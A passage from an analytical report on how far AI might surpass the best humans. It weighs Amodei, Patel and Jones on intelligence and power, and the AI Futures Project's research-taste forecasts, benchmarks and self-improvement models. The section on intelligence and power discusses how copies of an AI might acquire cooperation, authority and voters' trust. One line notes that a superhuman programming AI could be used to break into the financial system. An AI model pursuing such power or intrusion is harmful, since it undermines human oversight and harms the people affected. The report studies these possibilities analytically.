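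Amodei still expects high returns to intelligence in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

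The delay over CRISPR is good evidence that cleverer researchers could have moved faster. The repeated success of a few people is weaker evidence, since cumulative advantage could also explain it. Even the tenfold gain expected by Amodei, an optimist, would be small compared with the increase in thinking, since a million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people.

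Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over time. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, four for analysis and planning and six for experiments and trials. An AI that did the analysis and planning instantly would still need six years, which is about 1.7 times as fast. If it also invented a laboratory test that replaced five years of experiments, it would need only one year, which is ten times as fast.

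Some readers think Amodei underrates this effect. One commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, argues that humanlike robots alone could speed up real-world experiments at least tenfold, because the AI would no longer have to work through people. That seems possible when the delay comes from waiting for a technician, but a robot can't make a mouse age faster. Another reader doubts that anyone can rule out a way around the limits. This is fair, but we still don't know how long finding one would take.

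AI could also use its intelligence to improve AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or computing power only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that the effect is growing. They warn that a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow the process. AI might also improve quickly at AI research without improving as much at other economically valuable work, in which case firms that do that other work would gain little.

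### Intelligence and power

An AI with excellent plans still needs people to carry them out. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026) that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, he says, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Physicists don't run the world, and a president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Patel adds that developers train AI for tasks such as coding, which have little to do with gaining power.

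The Stalin example is a weaker objection to the definition than it looks. Legg and Hutter, who define intelligence in nearly those words, compare agents across the same range of environments, and a dictator's police and army are part of his environment. To compare Stalin with a physicist, we would have to give both the same starting position, many times over. But Patel is right that real starting positions differ and that a leader's results depend heavily on them.

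Several of Patel's readers replied that a machine could acquire both cooperation and authority. One said that power requires other traits as well as intelligence, but that someone with an IQ of 70 could hardly become president. Another said that an AI able to copy itself and share its memories is already a collective. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Patel's essay was also posted, a commenter imagined thousands of copies working towards the same goals, each with a great physicist's understanding and a politician's social skill.

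Copies of an AI that shared the same goals would have the kind of cooperation from the start that human leaders spend careers building. Authority is harder to get, because even a million copies can't sign a lease or direct a bank's staff unless people let them. One reader suggested that an AI could win trust by talking to every voter individually, which no human candidate could do. Another answered that people would still have no way to check who had approved its actions. But people may give an AI authority before it has shown good judgement, as Andon Labs did with its café.

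### Individuals and nations

Patel supports his argument with a contrast from the economist Garett Jones. Within a country, one extra IQ point predicts about 1% more income, but a country whose average IQ is one point higher has about 6% more income per person, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why your nation's IQ matters more than your own* (2015). Compounded over 15 points, the difference corresponds to 16% more income for a person and 2.4 times the income per person for a country.

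In *Hive Mind*, Garett Jones attributes the difference to benefits that go to other people. Groups with higher scores tend to save more, cooperate better and vote with more knowledge, and everyone in the country gains. These groups are also better at work in which one mistake ruins the product. If 100 workers each complete one step in making a computer chip, and each succeeds 98% of the time, about 13% of the chips work. Replacing one worker with someone who succeeds 99% of the time raises the number of good chips by only 1%, but replacing all 100 raises the share of good chips to 37%, almost three times as many.

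In work like this, one superior mind among ordinary colleagues would change little, but a firm staffed entirely by copies of that mind could do far better than its rivals. This follows from the arithmetic, whether or not Jones is right about nations.

The evidence about nations is much less secure. Rich countries have healthier children and better schools, which both raise test scores, so higher income may cause higher scores. The economists Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko found the same contrast between individuals and nations in mathematics and science tests, but thought comparing countries overstates how much the scores contribute to growth.

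Researchers also dispute the best-known national IQ figures, which Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen first published in 2002. The psychologist Rebecca Sear says they have no scientific merit, partly because some countries' samples contained too many children or rural people. Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of 'fundamentally flawed' database* reports that she has listed 174 studies that use the figures and that her complaints had led journals to retract two papers by November 2025. Jelte Wicherts, a statistician who examined the estimates for Africa, found that Lynn had chosen data unsystematically and in line with his expectations.

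Warne (2022) hopes for a middle course between accepting all the scores and rejecting the whole dataset. Garett Jones can also cite international school tests, where the top-scoring tenth of countries are about eight times as rich as the bottom tenth. These tests don't rely on Lynn's samples, but they also don't show whether intelligence causes wealth, so the sixfold contrast is weak evidence about what extra intelligence would do.

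### Why a small lead can decide a contest

When firms compete, a machine needs only to do better than its rivals. If ρ is −1, a firm with I at 100 produces only 9% more than one with I at 10 from the same physical inputs. If customers buy from whichever supplier is cheapest, that 9% could be enough to take the whole market from the rival, even though the economy as a whole would gain little.

Small advantages also build up when a contest repeats. Suppose that a machine and a rival compete for a long series of contracts, each of which moves $1 million from the loser to the winner, until one of them has nothing left. If the machine starts with a million dollars, its rival starts with b million, and the machine wins each contract with probability p, then

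machine's chance of taking everything = (1 − r^a)/(1 − r^(a+b)), where r = (1 − p)/p

| Machine's starting money | Rival's starting money | Machine's chance if p = 50% | Machine's chance if p = 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | 50% (by symmetry) | 98% |
| $10 million | $90 million | 10% | 55% |
| $1 million | $99 million | 1% | 8% |

In the formula, a is the machine's starting money in millions. When p is 50%, the formula does not apply, and the machine's chance of winning equals its share of the money. With equal starting money, an advantage too small to notice easily in any one contract almost guarantees eventual victory. The bottom row supports Patel, because a slightly better player who starts with almost nothing still usually loses.

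The advantage also has to last the whole contest, which takes about 1,200 contracts on average if both sides start with equal money and p is 52%. In that time, the rival can copy the machine's methods or buy the same AI. Real customers have habits and contracts that keep them with a more expensive supplier.

Some contests leave little room for intelligence to help. Garett Jones describes two experiments at Vanderbilt University in which students bargained. When they haggled only over the price of tin, those with higher scores on a business school entrance test did no better. When they negotiated a complicated contract for a shop in a mall, pairs with higher average scores found more ways to make the deal valuable to both sides. The students had probably all scored fairly well, so the tin experiment doesn't rule out an advantage for a much more capable mind. But it does suggest that a superior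 negotiator needs a complicated deal to benefit from its ability.

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, without any single AI outthinking everyone else. One reader replied that outcompeting and outthinking are hardly different, since Amazon wins by thinking hard about its supply chain. The reader has a point, because a firm that sets slightly better prices and orders slightly better stock every day is outthinking its rivals, even if none of its decisions looks brilliant.

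Rivals can also harm each other, and Charles Jones warns that weak links may make this easier even as they slow the benefits of AI. In the example with ten equally important tasks, making one task ten times as productive raises output by about 10%, while making it a tenth as productive lowers output by 47%. Someone using a superhuman programming AI to break into the financial system could therefore do far more harm than the good they could do by using it to write better software for that system.

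### Gains that don't need better reasoning

Smith takes seriously Chollet's suggestion that human reasoning is already close to its limit, but still expects AI to bring large gains. One reason is that people can add AI workers by building more data centres, whereas the number of human workers depends on births. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture land in any city. In the saturation model, adding AI workers raises I, but output would still level off if nothing else changed. Smith also expects robots to do more of the physical work, which would raise P.

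AI could also gather practical knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. No single employee can explain how this is done, because each knows different tricks and may not notice using them. Smith imagines factories where cameras, gloves and other sensors record everything the staff do, and an AI suggests small improvements and learns from the ones that fail.

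This seems to me the most convincing of Smith's examples, because many small gains multiply. A hundred improvements of 0.5% each would raise output by 65%. The gains at the textile factories near Mumbai suggest that there is also a lot of existing knowledge to spread. But somebody has to test each suggestion on a real production line. If a factory can try two a week and one in five works, a hundred improvements will take almost five years.

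Smith's most speculative idea is that the world contains "cloud laws", regular patterns too complex for a person to grasp or explain but not for a machine. His main example is language, since linguists never found simple rules that produce natural conversation, yet AI now converses fluently. He suggests that economies or turbulent air might have similar patterns. But developers could train AI on trillions of words, and there are far fewer records of recessions. Turbulence is a better candidate because researchers can produce as much of it as they like in a wind tunnel.

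## Do forecasters expect AI to reach such a margin?

Most AI forecasts give a date when machines will match people or take over a certain share of jobs. The AI Futures Project also forecasts how far machines will surpass the best people, using the differences among people as its unit. Its model focuses on AI research because an AI that was good at it could help build a better successor.

### Research taste as a unit

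The AI Futures Project's model, published in December 2025, separates coding, which turns an idea into a working experiment, from research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Someone with twice the taste gets twice as much progress from each experiment, so taste, unlike IQ, can be compared in ratios.

The model assumes that taste among researchers at a leading AI company follows a lognormal curve. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the best in a thousand, about 3.1 standard deviations (SDs) higher, has a taste of 3.7. Each SD therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. The evidence for this is thin. A survey with only 12 responses suggested that an SD near the top is worth about as much as one in the middle, which fits a lognormal curve.

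The model's "superintelligent AI researcher" must lead the top researcher by twice the gap between the top and the median. On a lognormal curve, the worst researcher in a thousand is as many SDs below the median as the best is above it, so twice that gap equals the distance from the worst to the best. For this one skill, the project's rule therefore requires the same margin as this report's question, although it compares only researchers at one company. The last column of the table uses the model's estimate, explained below, of how taste grows with computing power.

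| Position | SDs above the median | Taste | Effective computing power, compared with an AI of median taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Top researcher | 3.1 | 3.7 | about 200 times |
| AI ahead of the top by the gap from median to top | 6.2 | 14 | about 38,000 times |
| AI ahead of the top by twice that gap | 9.3 | 51 | about 7.5 million times |

An AI in the bottom row would get about 14 times as much from each experiment as the best human researcher. If taste followed a bell curve that far out, about one researcher in 10^20 would reach that level. The 51 is an extrapolation, since nobody has seen what a researcher nine SDs above the median could do.

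### How taste feeds back into AI progress

Effective computing power combines the computing power used to train an AI with the efficiency of the software. If better methods achieve the same result with half the computing power, effective computing power doubles. In simplified form, the model says

AI's taste ∝ (effective computing power)^m

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ taste × rate of experiments / (software efficiency)^β

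The exponent m measures how quickly taste improves, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the December version, the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, gave m = 0.248 and β = 0.315. If software efficiency doubles while everything else stays fixed, AI's taste rises by 19% (2^0.248), but keeping up the same rate of progress takes 24% more research effort (2^0.315). The improvement in taste doesn't quite offset the extra difficulty, so progress from taste alone gradually slows.

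Lifland was very unsure of these numbers. In 38% of the simulations, taste improved fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more computing power or better coding. In the other simulations, AI could still reach the larger margin but usually needed more computing power.

The value of m comes mostly from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other tasks. That took from three years for identifying objects in photographs to about five decades for chess. The model also sets an upper limit on taste, so growth slows as AI approaches that limit. In most simulations, the limit makes little difference to how soon AI reaches superintelligence.

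### The forecasts and their revisions

The forecasts start from an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's settings gave a 26% chance of going from there to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43% chance of less than three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on making computer chips and because companies with plenty of AI workers could choose research that needs less computing power.

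These percentages apply only once an automated coder exists, and during 2026 the project came to expect one sooner. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was faster progress in AI coding, including a shorter doubling time for METR's time horizons. In August, the project reported only slightly earlier dates, although it had added other ways of estimating them. It also judged very fast progress less likely after accounting for the time needed to retrain a model before it can benefit from a new method.

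The change in November was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

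These forecasters all now expect an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They published quickly and warn that their work may contain errors. They don't yet know why their model underestimated progress, and the size of its error is a reason to distrust its exact dates.

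Both milestones require AI to replace or outperform the best people, but not to lead them by twice the gap. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But one doubling of speed at one company doesn't show that more doublings will follow.

Few surveys of AI researchers cover such a margin. In a 2022 survey, however, AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate the chance that machine intelligence would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of that point. The median answer was 60%. But AI Impacts explained the phrase as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so an AI that only matched the best people at a thousandth of the cost would count.

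### Tests of research taste

When the AI Futures Project built its model, nobody had measured AI's research taste well. Sherburn (2026) did so in *TasteVal*, using eight unpublished AI research problems. The AI being tested chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI did all the coding, so coding skill couldn't affect the comparison. If the tested AI reaches an expert's score with half as much computing power for experiments, Sherburn counts it as having twice the expert's taste. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard.

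The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of that standard, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The sample is small, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

A rough calculation places this result on the AI Futures Project's scale. With 24 experts and eight problems, the human standard is roughly the best of three people. If the experts differ as much as the project assumes, the best of three would typically have 1.4 times the median taste. Opus 5.5 would then have about 3.3 times the median taste (with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 6.3), close to the top researcher's 3.7.

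An AI's taste would have to double about four more times to rise from 3.3 to 51. Sherburn found that the best models' taste doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. AI would reach the level of a superintelligent researcher in about a year at the recent rate, or about 4.6 years at the older one. The faster trend covers only a short period, during which the models' final scores on the problems improved no faster than before.

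TasteVal gives the model a problem, so it doesn't test whether the model can choose a good one. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer, because the model has to judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the benchmark's answers 60% of the time, while experienced researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The test has only 92 pairs, and Fable 5 is no longer Anthropic's best model.

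TASTE also couldn't detect a large lead over people, because its correct answers are the researchers' judgements. A model that correctly identified a flaw they had all missed would lose marks. To show that a machine's choice of problems was far better than people's, researchers would have to work on both sets and compare what they discovered.

### How far is software from its limits?

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models the same feedback without any growth in computing power. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that it would fit more than three years of ordinary AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years' progress.

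For their model, they guess that software efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI takes over AI research. Even the low end, a millionfold improvement, would be more than enough for the margin in the AI Futures Model, where going from the top researcher's taste to twice the gap takes about 38,000 times as much effective computing power. If both estimates are roughly right, the limits of software are unlikely to prevent that margin. But the first estimate can't be checked, because it depends on methods that nobody has invented.

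The two models also use different units. Davidson and Houlden express progress as equivalent to adding more researchers working in parallel, while the AI Futures Project considers the quality of each researcher's taste a more natural measure. Taste is closer to what this report asks about, which is one machine being much better than the best person.

### The case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who expect AI to improve itself at an accelerating rate haven't given nearly enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim. He points out that good ideas become harder to find as a field develops, and that a process can't go faster than its slowest necessary step. He adds that in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance.

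The point about ideas is the strongest, and the AI Futures Model includes it as β. With Lifland's December settings, better taste alone would not keep progress accelerating in the model, as Thorstad argues. The point about steady gains depends on the scale used to measure them. If a chess engine gains 400 Elo points every decade, its rating rises steadily, but its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by ten over the same period.

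The November evidence weakens the argument about slow steps but doesn't refute it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed from extra AI labour already rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop progress almost at once. Davidson thinks such a shortage could still stop progress later. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, in which case companies couldn't discover them without more computing power.

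Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes a July 2026 report which found that unlimited AI researchers might still be unable to work in parallel, which could delay runaway progress even after AI automates the research. A million researchers can't shorten a series of experiments that each depend on the result of the one before. Choosing better experiments could help more than adding researchers, because it would reduce the number of experiments needed.

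Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take an intermediate position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving fast and consider automated AI research a serious possibility, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on what AI can do. Their view is compatible with a forecast of a 51-fold lead in research taste, but it contradicts the idea that such a lead would quickly change how most firms work.

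### Which guesses matter most

Researchers can measure some of the inputs to the AI Futures Project's model: METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue and, since October, part of research taste. The project admits that many of the others are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reaches broadly similar conclusions with fewer inputs, which suggests that the AI Futures model's complexity doesn't drive its results. The predicted date of near-complete automation depends most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how quickly AI takes over research tasks as it improves. METR still considers its estimates of software progress highly uncertain.

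The rate at which AI's taste improves matters most for what happens after that. The AI Futures Project names it as the biggest reason Kokotajlo expects faster progress than Lifland. The table uses each forecaster's taste settings from the August update and Lifland's December values for everything else. Progress can keep accelerating through taste alone only if taste rises by more than 24% with each doubling of effective computing power.

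| Forecaster | Rate at which AI's taste improves (model setting) | Top researcher's taste, as a multiple of the median | Gain in AI's taste per doubling | Does progress keep accelerating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 19% | No |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 22% | No |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 28% | Yes |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 30% | Yes |

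These fairly small differences between people who work together and have seen the same evidence change the answer from no to yes. Researchers could narrow the differences by repeating tests like TasteVal on new models for a few years.

The model's weakest step is its conversion from AI research ability to general ability, which the AI Futures Project calls "very rough". More data on research taste would not fix this, because an AI could have 51 times the median researcher's taste in experiments and still be worse than an ordinary manager at negotiating a lease or noticing that staff are about to leave. The conversion matters little for predicting when AI will automate AI research, but a forecast of superintelligence at virtually all tasks depends on it.
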